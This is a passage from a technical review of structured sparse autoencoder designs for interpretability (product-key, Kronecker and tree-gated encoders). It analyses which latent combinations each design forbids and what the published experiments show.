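Masked slots make less difference. They arise when the number of latents isn't a perfect square. For example, 18,432 latents need a grid of 136 by 136, which has 64 extra slots. EleutherAI's code numbers the slots row by row and masks the surplus, so all 64 are in the last row. A pair can be active without a crossing latent if one of the two corners it would need is masked, which is true of about 0.4% of all pairs. The code masks slots only after it has chosen the best rows and columns, so masked slots can also take the place of valid ones, and the search is no longer quite exact.

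Giving each latent its own learned offset would remove the constraint, since the two sums would no longer have to match. But the fast search also depends on each score being only the sum of a row score and a column score. With offsets, the search would no longer be exact, because a latent with a large offset could belong in the top $K$ even if its row and column both scored poorly.

Huang and colleagues give each row and column several numbers instead of one and combine them through a small learned matrix. This allows patterns of scores that sums cannot produce, but makes the search approximate. For example, suppose rows 1 and 2 have the numbers $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, columns 1 and 2 have the same, and the matrix is the identity. Then slots (1,1) and (2,2) score 1 while (1,2) and (2,1) score 0, which is impossible with sums. To keep the search fast, the layer first picks promising rows and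 columns using simplified scores, then computes the full scores for their combinations. *UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) keeps this kind of scoring in a model with 120 billion parameters. KronSAE, by Kurochkin and colleagues, instead multiplies the two parts.

### EleutherAI's product-key transcoders

EleutherAI tested product keys in transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they predict the output of one of the network's feed-forward layers from that layer's input. EleutherAI's version also has a skip connection, a linear map from input to output that runs alongside the sparse code. Its encoder computes two lists of scores from the whole input, adds them in pairs and keeps the top $K$. EleutherAI writes in its post that "it is not possible to represent arbitrary combinations of latents", but doesn't identify which combinations are ruled out.

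The experiments used three layers of SmolLM 2 135M, a small language model. The expansion factor, which is the ratio of latents to input dimensions, ranged from 32 to 512 for the product-key transcoders and from 16 to 128 for the flat baselines. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, or about 0.3 billion tokens of educational web text. $K$ started at four times the input dimension and fell over the first four fifths of training. The released models, EleutherAI's *pkm-coders*, have a final $K$ of 64 or 128. The printed code returns $K$ latents in total, which works only with a single head, so at most 10 active latents can have no sub-key in common when $K$ is 64, and at most 15 when $K$ is 128.

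At the same expansion factor, product keys trained faster but reconstructed worse, so they needed more latents to match a flat transcoder's unexplained variance. Up to a certain size they were still worthwhile, because a product-key transcoder could have up to four times as many latents and still finish training sooner. At an expansion factor of 512, however, training took longer than for flat baselines that reconstructed better, partly because memory limits forced the batch size down from 32 to 2. The advantage also wasn't consistent across the three layers, and the training curves suggested that more data would not close the gap. EleutherAI was unsure whether product keys are worth using.

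Both the forbidden combinations and the small number of projections a product-key encoder computes could contribute to the gap. Activations in SmolLM 2 135M have 576 dimensions. At an expansion factor of 32, the dictionary has 18,432 latents, and the encoder computes all their scores from only 272 projections. The latents don't respond to changes in the activation that leave these projections unchanged, so the sparse code ignores more than half of the input's dimensions. Even at an expansion factor of 128 there are only 544 projections, and the encoder can cover the whole input only at the two largest sizes. The need for larger expansion factors could come from this bottleneck, the crossing rule, or both. Researchers could try to separate the two by keeping the trained atoms and searching for better codes with a slower method, first with the crossing rule and then without it.

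Product-key latents scored slightly higher than flat ones in every interpretability comparison. For 200 random latents per transcoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from example texts, then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The training runs used a twentieth of EleutherAI's usual data, which lowered all the scores somewhat. The higher scores for product keys are mild evidence that forced crossing latents don't ruin individual latents. But the test scores each latent separately, so it can't detect a missing combination. The post lists feature absorption as a planned comparison but gives no result for it.

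EleutherAI found that latents in the same group have more similar atoms (measured by the absolute value of their cosine) and more similar explanations than latents in different groups, and calls this a natural grouping. If the groups are rows or columns of the grid, some similarity is unavoidable, because latents that share a sub-key share half of their score and tend to be active on the same text. The crossing rule also favours similar atoms, because latents that the encoder forces to appear together do less damage when their atoms are related. So the groups may reflect the encoder more than how SmolLM organises its concepts.

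### Models built from product-key experts

A few researchers have built product keys into the language model itself, hoping to make it readable without a separate dictionary. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 262,144 experts per layer, each a very small network meant to specialise in one thing. An earlier design, PEER, also used product keys to choose among such experts, but it stored each expert separately. Park and colleagues estimate that a million of those experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model of moderate width. MONET instead assembles each expert from two parts, one for its row and one for its column, so it stores only 512 parts of each kind per layer.

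Monet also skips the last top-k step. Each head selects some rows and columns and uses every expert where they intersect, so its active experts always form a full rectangle. Activating two unrelated experts in the same head therefore also activates the two experts where one's row crosses the other's column. For $r$ unrelated experts, at least $r^2$ must be active instead of $r(r+1)/2$.

The better of two Monet designs, at 1.4 billion parameters, performed slightly worse than a conventional model of similar size trained on the same amount of text, averaging 0.478 on eight benchmarks against 0.484. The evidence that each expert has one meaning is weaker than the evidence on performance. Park and colleagues present expert 147,040 as specialising in chemical compounds, and its strongest examples include HClO and SO2. But they also include "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like product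 labels, so the expert may respond to letters in formula-like names.

*Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post, describes a later attempt that builds on PEER and Monet, with up to 12 active experts per layer and token. Its author says that the experts have not yet been shown to have single meanings. A commenter warns that two experts could jointly encode a third concept, so that one alone means "dog", the other alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". The author proposes checking whether experts are active together more often than independent experts would be. In a layer with product keys, that check would raise false alarms, because crossing experts are active together even if the underlying concepts are independent. Comparing the layer with an untrained one of the same design would show how much of the joint activity comes from the grid.

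## Kronecker encoders: latents that fire only when two parents fire

Product keys place all of a dictionary's latents in one large grid and add a row score to a column score. KronSAE, the encoder by Kurochkin and colleagues, uses hundreds or thousands of small grids and multiplies the two scores. Multiplying and adding rule out the same sets of active latents within a grid, but using many small grids restricts those sets far less over the whole dictionary.

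### From parents to latents

The encoder divides the $F$ latents into $h$ heads. Each head is a grid with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, so $F = hmn$. For each head the encoder computes $m + n$ numbers from the activation $x$, the pre-latents:

$$p = \text{ReLU}(Px), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(Qx).$$

The $m$ entries of $p$ belong to the rows and go by the name of base pre-latents. The $n$ entries of $q$ belong to the columns and are the extension pre-latents. Every latent has one parent of each kind, and its score is

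$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\, q_j}.$$

Kurochkin and colleagues call this function mAND because it behaves like a smooth version of logical AND, giving a positive score only if both parents are positive. The square root keeps the score on the same scale as the parents. Two parents at 3 give a score of 3, where the plain product would give 9.

The encoder then flattens all the grids into one list of $F$ scores and applies TopK to the whole list, so the heads compete for the same $K$ places. The decoder is ordinary, with a separate atom for every latent. Each atom starts as the sum of its parents' encoder vectors, scaled to length 1, and training can then move it anywhere.

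### Which supports a head can produce

Suppose a head with two rows and two columns has $p = (4, 1)$ and $q = (9, 1)$. The scores are 6 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 1 in the second, so all four latents are on before TopK. At that stage, the positive scores always fill a complete rectangle, where the rows with a positive base meet the columns with a positive extension.

TopK then cuts pieces off the rectangle. If the weakest score to make the top $K$ in the whole dictionary is 2.5, this head keeps (1,1) and (2,1). Ties aside, a latent survives when $p_i q_j$ exceeds the square of some cutoff $\theta$ that all latents share, and taking logarithms gives

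$$\log p_i + \log q_j > 2 \log \theta.$$

A latent fires only when a row number plus a column number exceeds a common threshold. This is the product-key rule, so the exchange argument carries over. The scores satisfy $z_{11} z_{22} = z_{12} z_{21}$ (in the example, $6 \times 1 = 2 \times 3$), so (1,1) and (2,2) cannot both be active unless (1,2) or (2,1) is active too. The encoder's learned offsets don't change this, because the encoder adds them to the parents, where each offset shifts a whole row or column. The head therefore cannot produce the support $\{(1,1), (2,2)\}$.

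Combinatorics has an exact count of what remains. Write a head's support as a grid of ones and zeros. The rule forbids any two rows and two columns that have ones at two opposite corners and zeros at the other two. Grids without this pattern are known as lonesum matrices, because the row and column totals alone are enough to reconstruct them. Brewbaker (2008), in *A Combinatorial Interpretation of the Poly-Bernoulli Numbers and Two Fermat Analogues*, proved that the number of them with $m$ rows and $n$ columns is

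$$\sum_{j=0}^{\min(m,n)} (j!)^2 \begin{Bmatrix} m+1 \\ j+1 \end{Bmatrix} \begin{Bmatrix} n+1 \\ j+1 \end{Bmatrix},$$

where the symbol in braces is the number of ways to divide the upper number of objects into the lower number of non-empty groups. For a 2 by 2 head this gives $1 + 9 + 4 = 14$ of the 16 conceivable supports, and the two missing ones are the diagonals. For a 4 by 4 head it gives $1 + 225 + 2{,}500 + 3{,}600 + 576 = 6{,}902$ of 65,536.

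A head can produce all of these if $K$ is at least the number of latents in the head. Bényi and Hajnal (2015), in *Combinatorics of Poly-Bernoulli Numbers*, describe how to reorder the rows and columns of any lonesum matrix so that its ones form a staircase. If a row with $r$ ones has base value $2^r$ and the $c$-th column has extension value $2^{-c}$, their product is at least 1 exactly where $c \le r$, so a cutoff just below 1 reproduces the staircase.

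The same formula, with a count of the pairs that share no parent, gives these figures for several head shapes:

| Head | Projections per latent | Supports the rule allows | Share | Pairs in the head that share no parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 8 | 1.125 | 256 of 256 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 by 2 | 1 | 14 of 16 | 88% | 33% |
| 2 by 4 | 0.75 | 146 of 256 | 57% | 43% |
| 4 by 4 | 0.5 | 6,902 of 65,536 | 11% | 60% |
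| 4 by 8 | 0.375 | 7,107,302 of about 4.3 billion | 0.17% | 68% |

A flat encoder needs one projection per latent. Every Kronecker head shape that needs fewer also rules out some sets of latents firing together. The 2 by 2 head is a poor choice because it saves no projections, yet two diagonally opposite latents can't fire without the other two.

The rule also ties together the strengths of latents that are active together. A 4 by 4 head computes 16 scores from eight numbers, and doubling every base while halving every extension leaves every score unchanged, so only seven of the 16 scores can vary freely. For example, if two latents in one row of the grid score 6 and 2, and the latent below the 6 scores 3, then the latent below the 2 must score 1, whatever the text contains.

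### Many small grids against one large one

A dictionary of 16,384 latents in 4 by 4 heads has 1,024 heads. Each latent shares a parent with six of the 15 others in its head, and the crossing rule applies to the remaining nine, or 60%. Each latent can combine freely with the 16,368 latents in other heads. The rule therefore restricts 9 of 16,383 possible partners, about 0.05%, compared with 98% when the same number of latents form a single 128 by 128 grid.

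Counting whole supports without the limit $K$ gives a similar contrast. *Asymptotic Enumeration of Lonesum Matrices* (Khera, Lundberg and Melczer, 2019) gives a formula for the number of lonesum matrices in large square grids. By that formula, the 128 by 128 grid allows about $2^{1565}$ supports. The 1,024 small heads allow $6{,}902^{1024}$, or about $2^{13059}$, and a flat dictionary allows $2^{16384}$.

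If the latents for French and "contract" are at opposite corners of one head, the unwanted crossing latents can add as much error as they do with product keys. But training can avoid this error much more easily by placing the two concepts in different heads, of which there are more than a thousand. Separating concepts that rarely occur together reduces error very little, so those may end up at opposite corners of the same head by chance.

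### Reconstruction and computation

Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAEs on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using educational web pages as the input text. The dictionaries had between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and $K$ was 50 in most runs.

The first version of the KronSAE paper compared KronSAE with a flat TopK SAE at equal compute. KronSAE needs less compute per training step, so it trained on more text. On Qwen, its explained variance was up to 4.3% higher when the budget was enough to train the flat SAE on 100 million tokens. The lead was 0.8% at 500 million tokens and gone at a billion. Since the lead shrank as the flat SAE got more data, much of it probably came from the extra text. On Pythia, though, KronSAE kept a larger lead than on Qwen at the two larger budgets. The current version reports more than 40% less encoder computation for a loss of under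 1% in explained variance.

Where that small loss comes from matters here, because it could be the price of the forbidden supports or simply of having fewer projections. A comparison of activation functions, made for another purpose, offers some evidence. It includes two head shapes and two dictionary sizes, each trained on a billion tokens. The number of projections in the second column follows from the head shape:

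| Latents and heads | Projections | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 in 4 by 8 heads | 12,288 | 0.822 |
| 32,768 in 2 by 4 heads | 24,576 | 0.834 |
| 65,536 in 4 by 8 heads | 24,576 | 0.835 |
| 65,536 in 2 by 4 heads | 49,152 | 0.844 |

The two dictionaries in the middle have equally large encoders and explain almost the same variance, although the one with 4 by 8 heads is under a far stricter rule. Its latents are twice as numerous, which may compensate for the rule. Still, explained variance here closely follows the number of projections. Unlike EleutherAI's smaller product-key encoders, all four compute many more projections than the activation has dimensions, so none has to ignore part of the input.

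The same experiment happens to test the crossing rule. Besides mAND, Kurochkin and colleagues tried multiplying the two parents, both with and without first applying ReLU to them. The product without ReLU isn't bound by the rule, because two negative parents also give a positive score. If both parent vectors are $(1, -1)$, latents (1,1) and (2,2) both score 1 and their crossing latents score −1. Lifting the rule this way didn't help, as the product without ReLU had the lowest explained variance in all four settings, 0.003 to 0.005 below the product with ReLU. However, it also makes each latent respond to two opposite conditions, which could hide a benefit. mAND had the highest explained variance in all four settings, by up to 0.012 over the product with ReLU.

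With $m = 1$ there are no crossing latents and the rule disappears. Kurochkin and colleagues found that such a KronSAE reconstructs about as well as a flat TopK SAE, as expected if the single base is just a shared gate for its row. This result doesn't support using the factorized encoder to save computation, because a head with one row needs $n + 1$ projections for $n$ latents. Smaller values of $m$ gave better reconstruction at the two larger training budgets, but at the smallest budget $m = 4$ did better than 2 or 8.

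### Why the latents score well

Interpretability scores, by contrast, fall slightly as $m$ gets smaller. Kurochkin and colleagues compared 3,072 latents from a KronSAE with 4 by 4 heads to 3,072 from a flat SAE. They scored the latents with a test similar to EleutherAI's, in which a language model explains each latent and predicts its activity. KronSAE's latents scored higher than both the flat SAE's latents and their own parents.

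The constraint may act as a useful prior that leads to cleaner concepts, but the higher scores could also come merely from narrower latents. KronSAE's latents were active less often and on a smaller variety of tokens, and latents with less variety in their tokens tended to score higher in both kinds of SAE. An AND of two conditions is narrower than either condition, so a larger grid could raise the scores this way. A latent that fires only on French contracts is easy to describe and would score well, even if the network represents French and contracts separately.

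KronSAE's lower feature absorption is harder to explain away. At five sparsity levels, from 16 to 256 active latents, it showed less absorption than the flat SAE, with about as much feature splitting. Kurochkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the heads, arguing that a latent for "elephant" in one head cannot fully absorb a latent for "starts with E" in another.

Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. The decoder is unconstrained, so the "elephant" atom can include the first-letter direction whichever head it is in. The encoder may be a better explanation. For absorption to be complete, the "starts with E" latent must also stop firing on the word "elephant". In a flat encoder, training can achieve that by adjusting the weights of that one latent. In a KronSAE, it has to lower one of the latent's parents, which also weakens every other latent with that parent and so discourages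 exceptions for single words. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it fits a remark in the current version of the paper that designs with more and smaller heads may show more splitting and absorption. Fewer latents share each parent in a smaller head, so an exception there would weaken fewer of them.

### Do heads collect related concepts?

As with product keys, some correlation within a group is unavoidable. To account for this, Kurochkin and colleagues compared a trained KronSAE with a randomly initialised one on 5,000 texts. Latents correlated more with others in their own head than with the rest of the dictionary, and the difference was larger after training, so training does place related latents together. The comparison doesn't show whether this happens because the concepts belong together or because the shared parents make other arrangements harder. Some correlated latents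 were also in different heads, so a head is not a complete list of related concepts.

Atoms with the same head, base or extension also form tight groups, which Kurochkin and colleagues suggest could be useful for steering a model's behaviour. Some of this clustering may be left over from the start of training, when atoms with a common parent contain the same vector. These shared vectors also make the crossing rule almost harmless at first. Before scaling, the atoms of (1,1) and (2,2) add up to $P_1 + Q_1 + P_2 + Q_2$, and so do the atoms of their crossing latents. Activating the wrong pair therefore gives nearly the same reconstruction as activating the right one, until training moves the atoms apart.

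Kurochkin and colleagues used artificial data to test whether KronSAE recovers known groups of features. They generated 256 sparse features that were correlated in blocks, compressed them with a small network, and trained SAEs with 256 latents on the compressed vectors. They then compared the table of similarities between atoms with the table of true correlations between features. They measured the match with the RV coefficient, which is 1 if the two tables are proportional and close to 0 if they have no pattern in common.

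In the first version of the paper, KronSAE reached a coefficient of 0.358 and the flat SAE 0.038. That comparison favoured KronSAE because the coefficient depends on the order of the latents. KronSAE numbers its latents head by head, which puts related ones next to each other, as in the blocks of the true table, while a flat dictionary's numbering is arbitrary. A simple reordering raised the flat SAE to 0.080. The current version uses a better matching procedure for both designs and averages over eight block patterns. The flat SAE now reaches 0.12 and KronSAE 0.17 to 0.30, depending on the shape of its heads, which reduces KronSAE's lead from ninefold to between 1.4 and 2.5 times. The data were also made of blocks, the kind of structure that heads assume.

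### Head 23 and the steroids

A trained head shows how the parents divide the work. In head 23 of a KronSAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the language model described base 3 as responding to the suffix "-like", to directions that indicate regions, and to spiritual concepts. The head has four extensions, and each forms one latent with base 3. The numbers in brackets are interpretability scores:

| Extension | The extension alone | The latent it forms with base 3 |
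|---|---|---|
| 0 | Comparisons with "than" and "as" (0.87) | The suffix "-like" (0.89) |
| 1 | Specific terms, names and abbreviations (0.66) | Steroids and hormones (0.84) |
| 2 | Spiritual concepts and the word "as" (0.80) | Spirituality and consciousness (0.93) |
| 3 | Directions and regions (0.84) | Directions that divide regions (0.91) |

Extensions 0, 2 and 3 each pick out one of the three meanings of base 3, as an AND gate should. Extension 1 combines with base 3 to give a latent for steroids, which neither parent's description mentions. Kurochkin and colleagues count this as new meaning that a simple intersection doesn't explain. But mAND gives zero unless both parents are positive, so base 3 must be positive wherever the steroid latent is active, and its description is therefore incomplete. In the current version of their procedure, the language model is given only 16 examples of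 each unit, which could easily leave out a fourth meaning.

Other heads contain similar surprises. In head 3, a base for forms of the verb "to have" combines with an extension for scientific instruments and acronyms to give a latent for antiretroviral therapy. The combination in head 177 is more intuitive, with a base for names of institutions and an extension for maps and institutional names giving a latent for names containing "Institute". Kurochkin and colleagues say they can't rule out artefacts of the dataset or of the automatic explanations.

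The grid makes it hard to avoid parents with several meanings. Base 3 has to be positive whenever any of its four latents should be active, so unless the four concepts are closely related, it will seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things. This makes the parents harder to interpret than the latents, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the parents as an index to the dictionary, but not for someone who reads only the latents.

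Parents with several meanings can also cause false alarms. The suffix "-like" makes base 3 positive, and the word "as" can do the same for extension 2, so a text with both could activate the spirituality latent without mentioning anything spiritual. Kurochkin and colleagues found that base 3 is strongest on comparisons and weakest on spiritual text, which would make this false alarm worse. The latent has a score of 0.93, so this presumably doesn't happen often.

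Each of these examples follows one base or one extension through its head, so its latents share a parent and the crossing rule doesn't restrict any pair of them. A text about Eastern mysticism, for instance, could activate the latents for regions and for spirituality together without activating a third. None of the published examples shows what happens to two unrelated concepts at opposite corners of a head.

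### Loosening the rule

Product keys would lose their fast search if each latent had its own offset. KronSAE doesn't rely on such a search. It already computes every latent's score, and the $F$ products take little compute compared with the projections. It could therefore multiply each score by a learned factor before TopK, and the equality behind the crossing rule would no longer hold.

JumpReLU, which Kurochkin and colleagues also tried with their encoder, has a similar effect because each latent gets its own threshold $t_{ij}$. For (1,1) and (2,2) to be active without their crossing latents, the thresholds must satisfy

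$$t_{11}\, t_{22} < t_{12}\, t_{21}.$$

For example, if the thresholds are 1 for the first two latents and 2 for the crossing latents, parents all at 1.5 activate exactly the first two. The opposite diagonal requires the opposite inequality. A trained head can therefore produce either diagonal but not both, and training can lead it to the more useful one.

The crossing rule still applies when KronSAE is combined with other designs. In a Switch SAE with factorized experts, it applies within each head, and latents in different experts still can't be active together. Matryoshka training changes only the loss, so the same supports remain impossible within each head.

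A different gate would rule out different supports. Kurochkin and colleagues mention plans for an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one parent is on. If base 1 and extension 1 are on and base 2 and extension 2 are off, XOR activates only (1,2) and (2,1), a support that AND cannot produce. But before any TopK step, a 2 by 2 XOR head always has an even number of active latents, so it could never activate just one.

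Kurochkin and colleagues note that they tested KronSAE only on mid-sized models and a single web corpus, and warn that a poor choice of $m$, $n$ and $h$ can cancel its gains in both efficiency and quality.

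## Trees with hard gates: latents that need an active parent

A latent in KronSAE needs two active parents, but those parents are only intermediate scores with no atoms. In a tree-structured dictionary, each latent has one parent, which is an ordinary latent with an atom and, ideally, a meaning. A "corgi" latent might have "dog" as its parent and be active only when "dog" is. This should stop "corgi" from absorbing "dog". Requiring a single parent becomes a problem when a concept has no single natural parent.

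### Supports that grow from the root

If a latent in a tree is active, so are all its ancestors up to the root. Every support is therefore a union of paths from the root.

A complete binary tree of seven latents has a root, two children and four grandchildren. Each grandchild has two options, on or off. Each child has $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ options, because it is either off, along with everything below it, or on, with $2 \times 2$ options below it. By the same reasoning, the whole tree has $1 + 5 \times 5 = 26$ supports, including the empty one, whereas a flat dictionary of seven latents has 128. Another level brings the tree to 15 latents and $1 + 26^2 = 677$ supports, about 2% of the 32,768 in a flat dictionary of the same size.

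The tree rule allows any two latents to be active together, provided their ancestors are active too. Two grandchildren of the root on different branches, for example, need the root and both of their parents, which makes five active latents. If the tree is right, the ancestors apply to the input anyway, because a text about corgis is also a text about dogs. Product keys also force extra latents to be active, but those are crossing latents, which may have nothing to do with the input.

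A gate turns off a child whose parent is off, but it never turns the parent on. So if the encoder misses a parent, the code also loses all of that parent's descendants. Suppose an encoder detects each concept on 95% of the occasions when it is present, independently of the others. A latent with three ancestors is then active on only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the occasions when it should be.

### Trees of image patches and topics

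The tree rule comes from work on wavelets, which are fixed patterns for describing images at several scales. Fine detail tends to appear only where there is also a coarser pattern, such as an edge. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues were the first to learn a dictionary's atoms under such a rule, in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010). They used the group penalty described earlier, with one group per latent, containing that latent and all its descendants.

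They tested the tree on 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural images by deleting some of the pixels and reconstructing them from the rest. With half the pixels missing, the tree lowered the error from 19.3 to 18.6 compared with a flat dictionary of the same kind. With 90% missing, it lowered the error from 72.1 to 65.9. The tree helped more when more pixels were missing, which fits the compressed-sensing result that trees reduce the number of measurements needed. In a tree of 13 topics learned from 1,714 machine-learning conference papers, common words were at the root and subfields such as neuroscience and optimisation were below. But the tree and the flat dictionary did about equally well at classifying newsgroup posts.

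In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the shape of the tree before training, and the atoms adapted to it. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) reports that atoms can organise themselves to fit an arbitrary structure. In the paper's image trees, children often look like sharper versions of their parents. A sensible-looking tree is therefore weak evidence that the data itself has that structure.

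Jenatton and colleagues note that the penalty can also fail to enforce the tree rule when codes must be non-negative, as in SAEs, because this requirement can set additional entries to zero. A gate avoids this problem because it checks the parent's final value.

### A small SAE under every latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a two-level tree for language models, the hierarchical SAE. Its top level is a TopK SAE. Each top-level latent also has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sub-latents. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and it keeps only the sub-latent with the highest score. The reconstruction is

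$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\, g_j(V_j x) \big).$$

Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the strength and the atom of top-level latent $j$, and $g_j$ is its small SAE. The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few numbers, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. With 16 sub-latents, $V_j$ reduces the activation to four numbers, so all 16 atoms lie in a four-dimensional subspace. They can't all be nearly perpendicular, since some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.45 in absolute value, but they don't interfere with each other because only one is active at a time.

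With 16,384 parents, 16 sub-latents each and $K = 32$, the second level gives the dictionary 17 times as many latents, while the active parents' matrices add only about 1.6% to the compute needed to score the top level.

Keeping only one sub-latent restricts supports far more than the tree does. Under the tree rule alone, a parent with 16 sub-latents would have $1 + 2^{16} = 65{,}537$ supports, because any set of sub-latents could accompany the parent. The hierarchical SAE has 18, because either everything is off, the parent is on with one of its 16 sub-latents, or the parent is effectively alone because the chosen sub-latent is close to zero. Two siblings can never be active together, which rules out only 15 of a sub-latent's roughly 278,500 possible partners, but those 15 are probably among the most closely related to it.

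Muchane and colleagues treat the sub-latents as alternatives within one category, such as breeds of dog. Some of the families they found fit this description. For example, one parent responds to question words and has sub-latents for "what", "where" and "who", and a word can be only one of these. But another parent responds to airports and has sub-latents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". All three would apply to the word "airport" in a sentence about a large American airport, yet the code can keep only one. A third parent covers marriage and has separate sub-latents for engagement and divorce, so it can't fully represent someone who gets engaged after a divorce.

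The hierarchical SAE was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a flat TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 sub-latents per parent, it matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much compute. Some of this gain must come from using more atoms, since each reconstruction uses 64 (32 parents and 32 sub-latents), compared with 32 for the flat SAE. A flat SAE with $K = 64$ would be a fairer comparison.

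Feature absorption was also lower than in the flat SAE on the first-letter test, and it increased more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Tree SAE

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, use deeper trees and let training influence which latent goes under which. They divide the latents into two or four layers. A latent's parent can be any latent in an earlier layer, or an imaginary root that is always on. If $f_i$ is the latent's value before gating and $p(i)$ is its parent, the final value is

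$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^* > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Latents under the imaginary root have no real gate. Siblings may be active together, unlike in the hierarchical SAE.

The gate alone doesn't give parents a general meaning, so Cao and colleagues add a layered loss. With two layers, it is

$$\|x - \hat{x}_1\|^2 + \|x - (\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_1$ is what the first layer contributes and $\hat{x}_2$ is what the second adds. The first term makes the parents reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the second lets the children correct the remainder. (Matryoshka SAEs have a similar loss but no gate.)

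A small calculation shows why this makes parents general. Suppose a parent has $n$ equally common children, each activation contains one child's concept, and each concept is an equal mix of a shared direction $g$ and a direction of its own. The loss is lowest when the parent's atom has a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ with $g$, which is 0.82 for two children and 0.95 for nine. With one child it is only 0.71, because the parent learns that child's concept and leaves the child nothing to add. Cao and colleagues' proof covers one parent and one child, and it allows this outcome.

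The third component moves dead latents, which have not been active for 10 million tokens. A child under a parent that is seldom on may never be active, and then it can't learn. The procedure runs every 3,000 training steps at first and less often later. It adds up the training loss on the activations where each parent was on, then assigns places for children one at a time, each to the parent with the most loss per child. If three parents have losses of 12, 5 and 2 and there are four places, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none. The D'Hondt method for allocating seats in a parliament uses the same arithmetic. Dead children then fill the places. A parent must be active at least once in 50,000 tokens to qualify, so the procedure doesn't give children to rarer concepts.

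Cao and colleagues trained these dictionaries on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 500 million tokens of text. The main versions have 24,576 latents, of which 32 to 80 are active at once. Each layer of a tree has its own quota of active latents. At the sparsest setting, the two-layer tree has 26 active latents out of 6,144 in the first layer and six out of 18,432 in the second. The second layer therefore contains three quarters of the dictionary's latents but less than a fifth of the active ones, regardless of the gating.

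Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than both flat TopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. It had less splitting and absorption than the flat SAE, but about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, which have no gates. The gate probably didn't reduce absorption below the Matryoshka level because it protects only one parent per latent. If "short" sits under a latent for adjectives, the gate keeps the adjective latent on whenever "short" is active, but the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S".

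The paper's reports of dead latents seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues list the high number of dead latents as a limitation, blame it on the rigid structure, and suggest softer gates. But in a test of the reallocation procedure on a four-layer tree, almost no latents were dead in any layer after 40,000 steps, while without reallocation 8% stayed dead in the third layer. The training settings probably explain the difference. That test used an extra loss to revive dead latents in every layer. The main versions used it only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the remaining dead latents move to the imaginary root, so some latents in the finished tree have no real parent.

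### Active together but unrelated

Before Tree SAE, researchers looked for parents and children in flat dictionaries by measuring activation coverage. This is the share of a child's activations on which the parent is also active:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{activations with both parent and child on}}{\text{activations with the child on}}.$$

Cao and colleagues show that high coverage doesn't imply a related meaning. One latent in a two-layer Tree SAE responded mainly to times, such as "today" and "morning". Three other latents were active only when this one was. Two of them were also about time, including one for Monday, but the third responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on these political words.

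In a gated tree, a child can fire only when its parent does, so coverage is always 100% and isn't evidence that their meanings are related. The gate may also create pairs with unrelated meanings. Any positive parent activation opens it, so if a political latent ends up under a time latent, training can make the time latent fire weakly on political words. However, Cao and colleagues found a similar unrelated pair in a Matryoshka SAE, with 98% coverage, so gates can't be the only cause.

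Latents that are active very often are another source of false parents. One latent in a four-layer tree was active on 20% of tokens and had no apparent meaning, yet many specific latents had perfect coverage with it. Its atom was close to the direction in which activations vary most.

The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose is a second test, the reconstruction condition, which requires both atoms to point towards the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction $d^*$ by training a linear classifier to detect when the child is active. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the parent's and the child's atoms, the score is

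$$\min(d^* \cdot d_p,\; d^* \cdot d_c).$$

Suppose the time latent has the atom $(1,0,0)$. If Monday's direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and its latent has the atom $(0,1,0)$, the two products are 0.6 and 0.8, and the score is 0.6. If the political latent's direction and atom are both $(0,0,1)$, the products are 0 and 1, and the score is 0.

This condition isn't enough by itself either. A latent for word beginnings like "Mon" and "Poly" matched the Monday direction more closely than the time latent did. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions.

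The comparison used 100 parents sampled from each dictionary. A parent-child pair counted as hierarchical if both atoms were among the five that best matched the child's direction. Tree SAEs had many more such pairs than flat, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs, although some of their pairs still failed. The test favours Tree SAEs somewhat, because the layered loss pulls each parent's atom towards its children's concepts. A high score shows that the parent helps to reconstruct the child's concept, which could be true even if the language model doesn't represent that concept as a kind of the parent's.

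Cao and colleagues also report that children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, and take this as a sign that siblings cover different cases. The low rate is weak evidence that the underlying concepts exclude each other, because the quotas alone would keep it low. In the sparsest two-layer tree, 26 active parents have an average of three children each, so about 78 children are eligible for six places. If the choice among them were random, a given sibling of an active child would be active about 6% of the time.

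### What a single parent rules out

A single-parent tree fails when a child feature appears without its parent, as an example with legal text and French shows. As before, let French have the direction $u$ and "contract" the direction $v$, and suppose the tree puts the contract latent under the French latent. The tree can encode a French contract, $3u + 2v$, exactly. Now let English have a perpendicular direction $e$, so that an English contract is $3e + 2v$. Because the French latent is off, the gate sets the contract latent to zero, and the squared error is 4.

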